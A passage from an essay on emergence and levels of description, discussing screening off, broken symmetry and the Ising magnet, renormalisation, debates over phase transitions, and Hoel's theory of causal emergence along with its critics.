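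The philosopher David Wallace raised an objection to Franklin and Knox's view. Every displacement can be recovered from the phonon variables, so the two descriptions contain the same information, and it is unclear why phonons should emerge from the lattice and not the lattice from phonons. Knox had introduced the general view in *Abstraction and its Limits* (2012), using the thermodynamics of phase transitions as her example. In that case, averages replace the molecular details, which cannot be recovered from them, and she originally thought that this irreversibility was important to novelty. The phonon example changed her mind, and she and Franklin now hold that explanations can be new even if the change of variables is fully reversible. They concede that emergence must run in one direction, and suggest also requiring the emergent level to be less fundamental, but they do not say what makes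 one level more fundamental than another. One reason to consider the atoms more fundamental is that they outlast the phonons when the crystal melts, but this reason comes from the physics of crystals and not from the change of variables.

### Boiling kettles, viruses and trout-turkeys

In *Emerging into the Rainforest*, Franklin and Robertson (2021) turn the view into a criterion for what exists. The rainforest is a philosophers' image for a world that contains viruses, glaciers and gases as well as fundamental particles. They call something emergent if it takes part in novel dependencies that screen off lower-level detail.

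Their example of screening off is a kettle. Let E be the event that the water boils, T the fact that its temperature is 100 °C, and M a description of how its molecules are moving. The definition of screening off has two parts:

- Unconditional relevance: P(E | M) > P(E). The motion of the molecules matters, because faster molecules make boiling more likely.
- Conditional irrelevance: P(E | T and M) ≈ P(E | T). For someone who already knows the temperature, the motion of the molecules adds nothing, or almost nothing. If two molecules swapped places, the kettle would boil all the same.

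The four-state chain from the previous section meets both conditions. Its exact state affects which group comes next, but if we already know the present group, knowing the exact state doesn't improve the prediction. Conditional irrelevance is therefore closure applied to one outcome at a time.

The approximate sign allows for exceptions, such as a gas whose molecules happen to have exactly reversed velocities, but some variables are still ruled out. According to Franklin and Robertson, total cholesterol fails as a cause of heart disease because the effect depends on whether the cholesterol is high-density or low-density, and knowing the total does not make that detail irrelevant.

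Screening off is still too weak a test of novelty, as Knox's kilograms show. Franklin and Robertson give the example of two stars that circle each other while the pair orbits a black hole. We can calculate the pair's orbit from its centre of mass without knowing where each star is. But the centre of mass obeys the same law of gravity as the stars, so Franklin and Robertson see no reason to say that a third object exists. They call a higher-level dependency novel only if it differs in type from the lower-level dependencies that give rise to it. The centre of mass of many independent random walkers satisfies closure but fails this test, because it also follows a random walk.

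In physics, a different type means a different mathematical form. Boltzmann's equation for a gas is irreversible, while the laws of motion for its molecules are reversible. In biology, it means that the whole can do things that its parts cannot. The tobacco mosaic virus is a rod 300 nanometres long, made of 2,130 identical protein units wound around a strand of RNA. It causes mottling on tobacco leaves, which none of its amino acids can do, and the same parts put together wrongly would be inert. Knowing that the virus is active is enough to predict the mottling, so the state of each protein is screened off. The division into virus and leaf also cuts across the division into proteins and RNA, since the virus and the leaf each contain both. Franklin and Robertson expect biologists to explain the virus completely from its parts, but they don't think this would make it any less real.

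A trout-turkey consists of one trout and one turkey, wherever the two animals are. To find out what it will do next, we have to check what each animal does and combine the results. No fact about the whole makes the facts about the animals irrelevant, so the trout-turkey fails the screening-off condition. The average position of all philosophers of science fails this condition for the same reason.

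These verdicts are sensible, but Franklin and Robertson assume that the laws and causes that biologists and other scientists describe are genuine. Their criterion can therefore help someone who already trusts the sciences decide which things to believe in, but it gives no independent reason to trust the sciences.

As Knox points out, it is also hard to say what counts as a different type of dependency. The equation for a single phonon variable, for example, has the form of one mass on one spring, which is hardly a new kind of law for atoms that were already behaving like masses on springs. Heat flow seems a better candidate, because conductivity depends on how far phonons travel between collisions, and no law about individual atoms has that form. Knox prefers to locate novelty in the relation between the two sets of variables. Franklin and Robertson regard the accounts as compatible, because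 scientists often find a new dependency by changing variables, and the dependency then makes the new explanation possible.

### A reasoner without limits

Much of this seems to be about human convenience. People prefer phonons because they can work with a few phonon variables but not with 10²³ coupled equations. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict every flash of the spring and the temperature throughout a diamond from the displacements alone. If such a reasoner had no use for the new variables, their novelty would reflect our limitations rather than a feature of the crystal.

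*Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?* (Robertson, 2021) argues that once scientists know the facts that appear in their own higher-level regularities, most of the underlying detail is irrelevant. Ecology depends on quantum mechanics, because matter that obeyed classical physics would not be stable and there would be no wildebeest to study. Yet the discovery of quantum mechanics left ecology as it was. Robertson denies that ecologists ignore quantum mechanics only because it is too hard for them, since most of the detail would also be irrelevant to someone better at calculating.

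Knox gives a similar answer in her chapter for Robertson and Wilson. She admits that talk of explanatory value may sound like talk about the people doing the explaining, but responds that the dependencies themselves are in the world. Whatever variables anyone uses, the compression of the middle spring depends on the distance between the masses and on nothing else about their positions, and choosing D just makes this easy to see.

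This answer is persuasive because predicting an outcome is different from knowing what it depends on. Someone could calculate the time of every flash without knowing that an equal push on both masses would have left the flashes unchanged. To learn that, the unlimited reasoner would have to compare many possible motions of the masses and find that the flashes depend only on x₁ − x₂. A reasoner who knows this has in effect found D, even without a separate symbol for it.

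But it does not support everything that Franklin and Knox claim. They define a novel description as one that explains things the old terms could not, yet they accept that one can explain the flashes with x₁ and x₂. For phonons, they argue that the useful abstraction is very hard to see among so many displacements, but a reasoner without limits would not have this difficulty. The strong claim, that the old variables cannot provide the explanation, therefore holds only for limited explainers like us. A weaker claim, that some variables match what an outcome depends on and others do not, holds for any reasoner. Franklin and Knox accept this kind of mixed verdict, since they describe their account as partly about knowledge and partly about the world.

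The match also depends on the outcome in question. D alone explains the flashes, but explaining the position of the left mass requires both S and D, so the new variables don't make that explanation simpler. Whether this makes levels relative to an observer's interests is a wider dispute.

Haug's *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* gives a different reason to think that some explanations are objectively better than others. If a very loud shout of the word "shatter" breaks a glass, an explanation that mentions the word's meaning is worse than one that mentions only pitch and intensity, because the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Haug applies this to an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A rigid square peg with sides of 15/16 inch fits through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across.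 The shapes, sizes and rigidity explain this. The bonds between the atoms add nothing to the explanation, and would add nothing even if only one material could form such a peg.

If Haug is right, a reasoner without limits would also have reason to prefer explanations without irrelevant detail. But this does not show that a better explanation requires a change of variables. In Haug's simplest case, a sphere moves in a straight line without spinning, and the better explanation of its position leaves out the equation for spin. The variable for position stays the same. So a better explanation is not always a sign of a new level, and Knox still needs her distinction between levels that are merely easy to define and valuable ones.

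### The teeth in a lobster's stomach

Physicists usually have equations for both levels, which makes a change of variables easy to identify. In *Novel Explanation in the Special Sciences*, Knox (2017) asked whether the account also works in biology and found the prospects good, at least where a certain kind of reduction is possible. Her chapter for Robertson and Wilson describes a small network of neurons that controls digestion in lobsters.

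The network has 30 neurons and lies on the wall of the gut. Ten of its motor neurons and one connecting neuron move three teeth inside the stomach in two patterns. In one, all three teeth squeeze at the same time. In the other, the two side teeth move in opposition to the middle tooth, cutting and grinding the food. Recordings of the muscles in live lobsters show both patterns. As with the masses on springs, the patterns differ in whether the parts move in step or in opposition.

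Knox treats the pattern as a new variable with two possible values. To explain how a lobster digests a tough meal, we can say that the meal stimulates a receptor in the stomach, which switches the network to cutting and grinding. Describing each neuron's activity would add little. The pattern also survives many changes in the individual neurons, whereas the sum and difference of two springs' displacements do not survive similar changes in the masses. Knox therefore counts the pattern as a weakly emergent level, although it is fully reducible.

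This example is less complete than the phonon example. Knox gives no formula for deriving the pattern from the neurons and no equation for how the pattern changes. She argues that a mathematical relation must exist because the network is so small and the patterns are just patterns in its output. That is plausible, but without the formula we can't check how much neural detail the pattern screens off. It is also unclear how far the example extends to larger nervous systems, where researchers may not know the relevant variables or the map that would produce them.

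## Reorganisation, broken symmetry and phase transitions

When a lobster's stomach switches from squeezing to grinding, its neurons start to fire in a different pattern. The two masses on springs, however, move just as before when we replace their positions with a sum and a difference. Many physicists think a new level appears only when the parts reorganise in a way that makes a new and simpler description possible.

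### From ammonia to crystals

The classic statement is *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson, a solid-state physicist, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the rest of the world. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they explained it.

That delay could reflect only the limits of physicists, but Anderson's theory of broken symmetry is about the matter itself. A law has a symmetry if some change, such as exchanging left and right, leaves it the same. His first example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen is slightly negative and the hydrogens slightly positive, so the pyramid has an electrical direction. Yet the laws are the same for both directions, and quantum mechanics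 allows the nitrogen to pass through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side, about 30 billion times a second. The only states that stay the same over time are equal mixtures of the two pyramids, and these have no electrical direction.

Heavier molecules turn inside out more slowly, and a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. Some crystals have an electrical direction. The opposite direction would have the same energy, but the crystal is so large that neither heat nor quantum mechanics could reverse it within the age of the universe. The crystal's state is therefore less symmetrical than the laws that govern it, and this is called "broken symmetry".

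Anderson used this to explain why solids are rigid. The atoms of a crystal have lower energy when they keep fixed positions relative to one another, so the crystal responds to a push as a single body. This also makes a short description possible, because a crystal's position and orientation determine roughly where all its atoms are, which is not true of a gas.

### Five conditions

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, offer a more general criterion. At a minimum, they take emergence to be a reorganisation of a system that supports a new and often smaller description, which screens off microscopic detail. They say that the term typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

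- Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation that has a short description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation lends itself to a new description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system acquires a new internal "alphabet" of basic elements with which it encodes regularities.
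- Generalisation: an adaptive system uses abilities that it gained on one task to do different ones.

Emergence does not require a sudden jump. Krakauer and colleagues count fluid dynamics as an example, although nothing abrupt happens in it. A jump is also not enough to establish emergence, since a computer program may fail until someone writes its last loop and then work perfectly, but this does not make its success emergent.

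The criterion is rather loose. Krakauer and colleagues do not say which conditions matter most, and in their conclusion they accept "one or more" of them. They also give no general test for a new organisation. Magnets are a good place to look for such a test, because physicists can calculate when a magnet's parts reorganise.

### The simplest magnet

In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom has a spin s that points either up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree, while heat flips them at random. *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) shows that the average value of a single spin in a magnetic field is tanh h, where h is the strength of the field relative to the temperature. This average is close to h when h is small and levels off at 1 when h is large.

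In a magnet, each spin's neighbours act on it like a field. The simplest approximation, mean field theory, replaces the neighbours with the average spin m of the whole magnet. The field is then proportional to m and inversely proportional to the temperature T, and the average it produces has to be m itself:

m = tanh(m Tc/T).

Tc is the critical temperature, which depends on the strength of the interaction and the number of neighbours. Suppose slightly more spins point up, so m = 0.01. At T = 2 Tc, the right side of the equation is only 0.005, so the imbalance shrinks and m returns to zero. At T = 0.9 Tc, the right side is 0.011, so the imbalance grows until m reaches about 0.53. If the initial imbalance had been downwards, m would have reached about −0.53. The final size of m is about 0.96 at 0.5 Tc and 0.17 at 0.99 Tc, and it is zero at Tc and above. Physicists call such a quantity an order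 parameter.

We can calculate m, the average of the spins, at any temperature, but it behaves differently below Tc. In a hot magnet m stays close to zero, and any small excess of up spins soon disappears. In a cold one m has one of two values and keeps it, so knowing this one number lets us predict a lot about the magnet's future. Distant spins are almost independent in a hot magnet, whereas in a cold one a spin at one end is evidence about the spins at the other. The cold magnet's state favours one direction even though the laws are still symmetric between up and down.

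Closure alone does not identify this change. If every spin interacts equally with every other, the chance that a spin flips depends only on its own direction and on m, so m is closed whether the magnet is hot or cold. Requiring reorganisation as well distinguishes the two cases.

The equation is inaccurate for real magnets near Tc. It implies that m shrinks in proportion to (Tc − T)^½ as the temperature approaches Tc, but the observed exponent is about 0.32. The exponents differ because mean field theory ignores fluctuations, which become correlated over very long distances near Tc.

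### Repeated coarse-graining

The renormalisation group is a method for dealing with these fluctuations. Physicists coarse-grain a system slightly, work out which interactions the coarser system has, and repeat. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course in quantum mechanics, demonstrates it on a chain of Ising spins. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)),

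where K is the strength of the interaction divided by kT. We now remove every second spin. The spin s₂ affects only the factor exp(K s₂(s₁ + s₃)), and adding up this factor for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 gives 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)). This equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they don't.

A direct interaction of strength K′ between s₁ and s₃ makes agreement more likely by exactly the same ratio if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. *Dynamical quantum phase transitions* (2015) also gives this rule in a neater form:

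tanh K′ = tanh² K.

The remaining spins form another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker interaction, so we can repeat the step. If K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.013. At half the temperature, K starts at 2 and takes a few more steps to get close to zero. K stays the same only at absolute zero, where it is infinite. At any higher temperature, spins that are far enough apart are practically independent, so the chain never becomes a magnet.

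The same calculation shows how coarse-graining removes microscopic details. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) extends the method to chains whose interactions alternate between two strengths, K₁ and K₂. Removing the spin between a strong and a weak link leaves a single link of strength K′, where tanh K′ = tanh K₁ · tanh K₂. Suppose the two factors are 0.9 and 0.4 in one chain, and both are 0.6 in another. Both products are 0.36, so the chains are identical once every second spin is removed, and no one could tell from the remaining spins which chain they came from.

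Unlike the chain, two- and three-dimensional magnets do have a phase transition. Removing spins from them creates new kinds of interaction, so physicists usually approximate. Menon and Callender's *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes* describes one method, which replaces each block of 3 × 3 spins with a single spin that points the way most of them do. The interaction between spins weakens at each step if the magnet starts above Tc, as in the chain, and strengthens if it starts below Tc. Exactly at Tc, the magnet contains clusters of aligned spins of every size, so the coarser magnet is statistically the same as the original, which physicists call a fixed point.

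Near a fixed point, some parameters grow with each step and others shrink. The distance from the critical temperature grows, so it is "relevant". Many details of the material shrink and are "irrelevant" at large scales. Two materials that differ only in irrelevant parameters approach the same fixed point and have the same exponents. This is why m vanishes in a magnet with the same exponent as the density difference between liquid water and steam at water's critical point. Closure and screening off require details not to matter, and the renormalisation group lets physicists calculate which details don't matter.

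### Infinite magnets and finite ones

Thermodynamics represents a phase transition as a singularity, a point where a quantity jumps or its graph has a kink. Statistical mechanics, the theory that derives bulk properties from the behaviour of many particles, calculates those quantities from a sum with one term, exp(−E/kT), for each microstate of energy E. Every term varies smoothly with temperature, and so does any finite sum of them. A finite magnet therefore has no singularity, and physicists obtain one only by letting the number of particles go to infinity. Physicists once disagreed so strongly about whether this step was needed that Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote at a meeting in 1937.

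In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, Batterman (2004) concludes that thermodynamics does not reduce to statistical mechanics at critical points. Batterman holds that the difference between two phases is a real physical discontinuity, which only a singularity represents correctly. A finite magnet's curve may be very steep, but smooth curves are "smooth no matter how sharp they appear", so on this view the magnet's curve doesn't even approximate the right kind of behaviour.

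Batterman's other example is a dripping tap. The Navier–Stokes equations develop a singularity as the neck of water breaks, and near that point the shape of the neck does not depend on how the drop formed. We can therefore use a singularity to identify which details are unimportant, even though the equations fail there. But Batterman accepts that the solution no longer holds once the neck is only a few atoms thick, so the example shows that singularities are useful in explanations, not that they exist in the water.

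Butterfield argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as novel, robust behaviour, and reduction as deduction. Physicists deduce the singularity by taking the limit of infinite system size, so behaviour can be both novel and deducible. He adds that a weaker kind of novelty already appears in finite systems, and that only this weaker kind is physically real.

Menon and Callender illustrate the point with an example of Butterfield's. Let g_N(x) be −1 on the left and +1 on the right, with a straight line of slope N joining the two parts around x = 0. The line gets steeper as N grows, but g_N has no jump for any finite N. Now let f_N be 1 at a point where g_N jumps and 0 everywhere else. For every finite N, f_N is 0 everywhere, but in the limit it is 1 at x = 0. This change seems to come from nowhere if we look only at f_N, but we can see g_N getting closer to a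 jump as N grows. The magnetisation of a finite magnet behaves like g_N as an external field changes from down to up.

Broken symmetry raises the same puzzle, because a finite magnet will eventually reverse its direction by chance. In the magnet where all spins interact equally, at 0.9 Tc, the typical wait grows roughly in proportion to e^(0.0082N), where N is the number of spins. This factor is about 2 for 100 spins, 3,500 for 1,000 spins and 10³⁵ for 10,000 spins. Even if every spin had a trillion chances to flip each second, the 10,000-spin magnet would keep its direction for far longer than the age of the universe. The infinite magnet, which never reverses, is a very good approximation to it, and the calculation for finite N explains why. This supports Fraser's view in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Systems* that the properties of large finite systems may explain the success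 of the infinite idealisation.

Menon and Callender also question whether phase transitions involve physical discontinuities. When a gas condenses, chance fluctuations form small droplets, most of which shrink away. Once a droplet passes a critical size, it grows until liquid replaces the gas. Clusters of spins go through the same stages in simulations of a finite Ising magnet.

Universality is harder to explain without infinite systems, because a fixed point exists only for an infinite system and nothing can be "almost" a fixed point. Menon and Callender reply that 1/N can be treated as one more relevant parameter. A large magnet near Tc then moves towards the fixed point as physicists coarse-grain it, and turns away only when the blocks become comparable in size to the whole magnet. The explanation has to refer to infinite systems, but it does not have to assume that any real magnet is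 infinite. They conclude that phase transitions are at most conceptually novel, meaning that the term "phase transition" groups together events that the theory of finite systems does not treat as a distinct class. Even this is doubtful, since physicists have proposed definitions of phase transitions that work for finite systems.

I find it hard to see what Batterman's argument still establishes against a reply of this kind.

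The remaining disagreement is partly about words. *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* separates two comparisons. Phase transitions emerge, in the weak sense, when we go from a few particles to many, while thermodynamics reduces to the statistical theory of the same many particles.

### Levels without reorganisation, and the reverse

Some higher-level descriptions work even though the system never undergoes a reorganising event. Air in a room obeys the equations of fluid mechanics without having passed through a phase transition. Even the change from liquid to gas can be gradual. According to Menon and Callender, we can heat liquid water under high pressure past its critical temperature of 647 K, lower the pressure, and cool it again. The water ends up as a gas, but its density never jumps. If a higher level required an abrupt event, whether steam counted as a higher level would depend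 on how the water had become steam.

Reorganisation can also fail to produce a simple description. As a liquid cools into a glass, the material becomes rigid and its molecules stop moving past one another, but they do not form the regular pattern of a crystal. In 1972, Anderson thought that glasses still raised questions of principle. Menon and Callender note that whether glass is a solid or a very cold liquid depends on the criteria used, and that no set is obviously better.

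Now suppose that in the magnet some pairs of spins have less energy when they agree and others when they disagree, with the pairs arranged so that the spins settle into one particular jumble of ups and downs or its reverse. Write this jumble as a list p₁, p₂, …, with each entry +1 or −1. The ordinary average of the spins is now close to zero at every temperature. But the average of pᵢsᵢ, which measures how well the spins match the list, obeys the same equation as before, m = tanh(m Tc/T). The magnet reorganises just as sharply at Tc, and a single number describes the result, but defining that number takes a list as long as the magnet. The map from the spins to that number is one of Carroll and Parola's incompressible maps. A real glass is even harder to describe, because the arrangement it freezes into depends on how it was cooled, so no single list would work for every sample.

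Krakauer and colleagues can accept such cases, since they require the reorganisation to support a new description compact enough to be useful. But then their criterion depends largely on whether a compact description exists, and we need to know what the reorganisation contributes.

### A change in the system or in its description

A higher level of description cannot require an event, although the word "reorganisation" suggests one, such as a piece of iron cooling below 1043 K and becoming magnetic. Two pieces of iron with the same microstate will behave in the same way from now on, even if one has just cooled and the other has always been cold. It would therefore be strange to say that only the one that just cooled has a magnetisation at a higher level.

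The theory of the magnet does not describe an event either, because the equation m = tanh(m Tc/T) gives m for magnets at different temperatures and does not include time. The physicist B. L. Hu makes a similar point in a 2011 talk, also titled *Emergence*, that the energy curves physicists use for phase transitions describe the possible states at each temperature, not how a system moves from one to another. In the renormalisation group, K shrinks at each step because physicists describe the chain more coarsely, not because anything happens to the spins.

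However, if only the description had to change, the requirement would add little to the previous section's criterion. Describing two masses on springs by the sum and difference of their displacements would count as a reorganisation, as would any other useful choice of variables.

A better reading compares the system with what the same kind of parts would do under other conditions. Cold iron qualifies because hot iron has no lasting magnetisation. Air qualifies because the fluid equations fail when there are too few molecules or when they rarely collide, even if the air has never been in such a state. Krakauer and colleagues seem to mean something like this, since they say that emergent properties typically appear when parts are added or the internal organisation changes. The centre of mass of many independent random walkers satisfies closure but does not qualify, because the walkers do not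 interact, however many there are.

On this reading, the result depends on what we compare the system with. Butterfield's definition likewise treats behaviour as novel relative to a chosen class of systems. A magnet's lasting direction is novel compared with a single spin or with hot iron, but not compared with another cold magnet. Physicists can easily find useful comparisons for magnets because they can vary the temperature and the number of spins. It is much less clear what to compare an animal or an economy with, since changing the number or arrangement of its parts may leave nothing that works.

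## Levels with stronger causes than their parts

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel introduced the theory of causal emergence with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. Under this theory, the coarser of two descriptions of a single system counts as a new level if its causal relations are stronger than those of the finer one.

### Effective information

Hoel measured the strength of causal relations with effective information, which Tononi and Olaf Sporns had introduced in 2003. The idea resembles a randomised experiment. To learn what a switch does to a lamp, it is better to flip the switch at random than just to watch it, because the people in the house may touch it only at night. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, treats a whole system this way, setting it to each of its n possible states equally often and recording the next state.

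Let pᵢ be the probabilities of the next state after someone sets the system to state i, and let p̄ be the average of these n distributions. Effective information is

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄),  where D(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/qⱼ).

D is the number of bits by which the consequences of one state differ from the average consequences, so EI is high when each state makes a large difference to what happens next. EI equals the mutual information between the intervention and its effect. A switch that reliably controls a lamp has an EI of 1 bit, and a dial with 256 positions, each giving a different brightness, has an EI of 8 bits. In Hoel's *a primer on causal emergence*, a faulty lamp comes on only 80 per cent of the time when the switch is up, which lowers the EI to 0.61 bits.

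A system can fall short of the maximum because its states have unpredictable effects or because different states have the same effect. Hoel separates the two:

determinism = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) / log₂ n,  degeneracy = 1 − H(p̄) / log₂ n,

where H is the entropy of a distribution, its uncertainty in bits. Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor. Degeneracy is 0 if the effects are spread evenly over all the states, and it rises as more states lead to the same few. The definitions give

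EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

Hoel calls the difference in brackets the effectiveness. Grouping states always reduces log₂ n, but EI can still rise if the effectiveness increases by a larger factor.

### Seven restless states and one that stays put

Hoel's simplest example is a chain with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system jumps to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. It never leaves the eighth.

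If we set the system to each state equally often, every state is also equally likely to come next, so the degeneracy is 0. Setting the system to one of the first seven states rules out only the eighth, which is worth log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. Setting it to the eighth settles the outcome completely, which is worth 3 bits. The average is

EI = (7/8) × 0.19 + (1/8) × 3 ≈ 0.54 bits.

Group the first seven states into one macrostate and leave the eighth on its own. Each macrostate always leads to itself, so the EI is 1 bit, the maximum for two states. The coarse description has nearly twice as much causal information as the detailed one, and the gap widens in larger versions of this system. With 999 states that move randomly among themselves and one that always leads to itself, the detailed chain has an EI of about 0.01 bits, while the grouped one still has 1 bit.

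Noise isn't necessary. If the first seven states all lead to state 1 instead, the detailed chain is perfectly deterministic but has the same EI, because so many states share an effect:

| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states, seven jumping at random | 0.18 | 0 | 0.54 bits |
| Eight states, seven leading to state 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.54 bits |
| Two groups, in either case | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

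Hoel also describes a noiseless network of six logic gates whose EI rises from 2.43 to 3 bits when the gates are grouped suitably.

Many good summaries fail this test. The four-state chain used earlier to illustrate closure has an EI of 0.53 bits. Knowing whether the chain is in group A or B predicts its next group as well as knowing the full state does, but the two-group description has an EI of only 0.19 bits. By Hoel's criterion, it is a valid description but not a new level.

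### Whether the comparison is fair

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2017 that the result depends on "a normalization issue" (*Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*). Setting the two macrostates equally often means choosing the eighth state half the time and each of the others one time in fourteen. Hoel's calculation for the detailed chain uses each state one time in eight, so the two numbers come from different experiments.

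Suppose we use the weights 1/14 and 1/2 for the detailed chain as well. The uncertainty about the next state is then 2.40 bits before we know which state was set and 1.40 bits afterwards, so the detailed chain also yields exactly 1 bit. If we give all eight states equal weight in both descriptions, the macrostates have weights 7/8 and 1/8, and both descriptions yield 0.54 bits. Either way, the coarse description loses its advantage. With matching weights, the macrostate of any system can never carry more information about the future than the microstate does, because the microstate determines the macrostate.

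A modified light switch illustrates the objection. Suppose the "up" position has seven notches, all of which light the lamp, and "down" has one, which leaves it off. A random choice among the eight notches carries 0.54 bits of information about the lamp, while a fair choice between up and down carries 1 bit. It would be odd to conclude that up and down have a causal power that the notches lack.

In the primer, Hoel replies that with matching weights, someone testing an ordinary switch would have to count the arrangements of atoms that make up "up" and "down", which no experimenter does. This reply defends giving the two positions equal weight well, but it doesn't explain why we should judge the atoms by a different experiment. Hoel thinks that using the switch's weights for the atoms would already treat them as a macroscale. Aaronson stood by the objection after reading a five-page response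 from Hoel.

*When the map is better than the territory* contains a more interesting defence, based on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy channel turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, and the amount of information that gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity is the largest amount that any choice of frequencies allows:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y).

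Hoel treats the system as a channel, with the present state as the input X and the next state as the output Y. A sender who uses all eight states as separate signals attempts to send 3 bits per step, but the receiver cannot tell the first seven apart. A sender who uses only two signals, "one of the first seven" and "the eighth", sends 1 bit per step without error, which is the channel's capacity. Hoel concludes that a macroscale works like an error-correcting code, and that some systems have a causal capacity that only a coarse description fully uses.

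The analogy is exact for this chain, but it doesn't answer Aaronson's objection. The capacity is the most information the detailed channel can transmit under any weighting of its eight states, and Hoel accepts that causal capacity can't exceed it. Grouping the states therefore identifies a good set of interventions, but it doesn't increase the information the detailed chain could already transmit. It still helps an experimenter decide which differences are worth testing.

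### What it means to set a macrostate

An experimenter who sets a macrostate has to set one of its microstates. Hoel defines the macroscopic intervention as an equal mixture of all the microstates in that macrostate. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object in *Causal Emergence* that this averaging makes interventions ambiguous.

We can see the problem by changing one state in Hoel's example. States 1 to 6 still jump at random among the first seven, but state 7 now always leads to state 8, which still stays put. If we group the first seven states as before, the averaged intervention leads to state 8 with probability 1/7. But the probability is 0 if we set any of the first six states and 1 if we set the seventh, so setting the group has no single effect.

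If we group state 7 with state 8 instead, each of the first six states leaves its group with probability 1/7, and the intervention is unambiguous. But after averaging, both groupings produce the same two-state chain, so both have an EI of 0.69 bits. EI therefore can't be used to tell a well-defined intervention from an ambiguous one.

Eberhardt and Lee also show that grouping states and leaving out a variable can give different results depending on which is done first. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 stays put. If we first group states 1 and 2, weighting them equally, the system has a one-in-two chance of staying in the group at each step, so it seems to have a one-in-four chance of still being there after two steps. If we first leave out the state at the middle step and look only at two-step changes, states 1 and 2 both lead to state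 3, so the chance is zero. Eberhardt and Lee trace such problems to the averaging and the equal weights, which are not part of the system itself.

### Causal powers or better explanations

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) asks what kind of causation EI measures. Hoel relies on an interventionist account, on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Philosophers developed this account largely to describe how scientists explain and control things. A higher EI means that our interventions have more predictable results, once we have chosen which outcomes to treat as the same. Dewhurst thinks this supports new causal explanations but not new causal powers.

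Dewhurst adds that every intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on a microstate, so any extra power at the higher level should have a counterpart at the lower level. Grouping a system's states does not change the system. Dewhurst therefore interprets Hoel's macrostates as real patterns in Dennett's sense, which efficiently capture something objective. If causation is just such patterns, this weak emergence may be all we need, but Dewhurst takes no side on that question.

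The role of noise supports this reading. In the theory of hard spheres in a closed box, each microstate has exactly one successor and one predecessor. A finite system with this property already has an effectiveness of 1, so no grouping can improve on it. Hoel leaves open whether fundamental physics is like this, and points out that practical models nearly always contain noise from the surroundings or from imprecise measurement. That is true, so some causal emergence may come from what a model leaves out.

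### A dozen other measures

If causal emergence were a quirk of one formula, other measures of causation should not show it. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, examined a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They found that nearly all combine two quantities or close relatives of them:

sufficiency = P(e | c),  necessity = 1 − P(e | not c),

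where c is the cause and e the effect. The philosopher Ellery Eells, for example, measured how much a cause raises the probability of its effect, which is sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Dividing this by necessity gives a measure due to the psychologist Patricia Cheng, and dividing it by sufficiency gives one based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis. All three also appear under other names in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

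Comolatti and Hoel tested the measures on a chain with 16 states in two groups of eight. The system always jumps to the other group, so it alternates perfectly at the group level. They varied how random the jumps between individual states were and how often those jumps converged on the same state. They weighted the states in three ways: equally, by long-run frequency, and with weights restricted to states similar to the actual one. Every measure was higher for the grouped description than for the individual states in some conditions, most often when the individual jumps were noisy or converged.

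The published version, *Consilience in Causation* (2025), reports one exception: average EI never rises if the weights are the long-run frequencies, because it is then ordinary mutual information, as Aaronson's argument implies. Comolatti and Hoel reply that mutual information is not generally considered a measure of causation.

The survey shows that causal emergence has sources other than unequal weights. In the switch with seven "up" notches, Eells's measure gives each notch a score of 1/7 as a cause of the light, since six of the seven alternatives would also have lit the lamp. The "up" position scores 1. But the notches score badly only because we divided one cause into seven that do the same thing, and any measure that gives higher scores to necessary causes will give lower scores after such a division. The higher score reflects the fact that the lamp depends on the position and not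 on the notch, but screening off already expresses that fact without a scale of causal strength. The grouped description's success in the test is also unsurprising, since Comolatti and Hoel designed the system so that this description would always be free of noise.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), Hoel drops EI and builds the theory on sufficiency and necessity, or on determinism and degeneracy, which generalise them. With the latter pair, the score of a description is

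CP = determinism − degeneracy,

where CP stands for "causal primitives". This is the old effectiveness, without the factor log₂ n. In the original eight-state example it rises from 0.18 to 1.

The new score, CP, also detects causal emergence in cases where EI does not. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state jumps at random within its own group. EI is 1 bit with or without the grouping, so there is no causal emergence under the first version of the theory. But grouping the states raises CP from 1/3 to 1.

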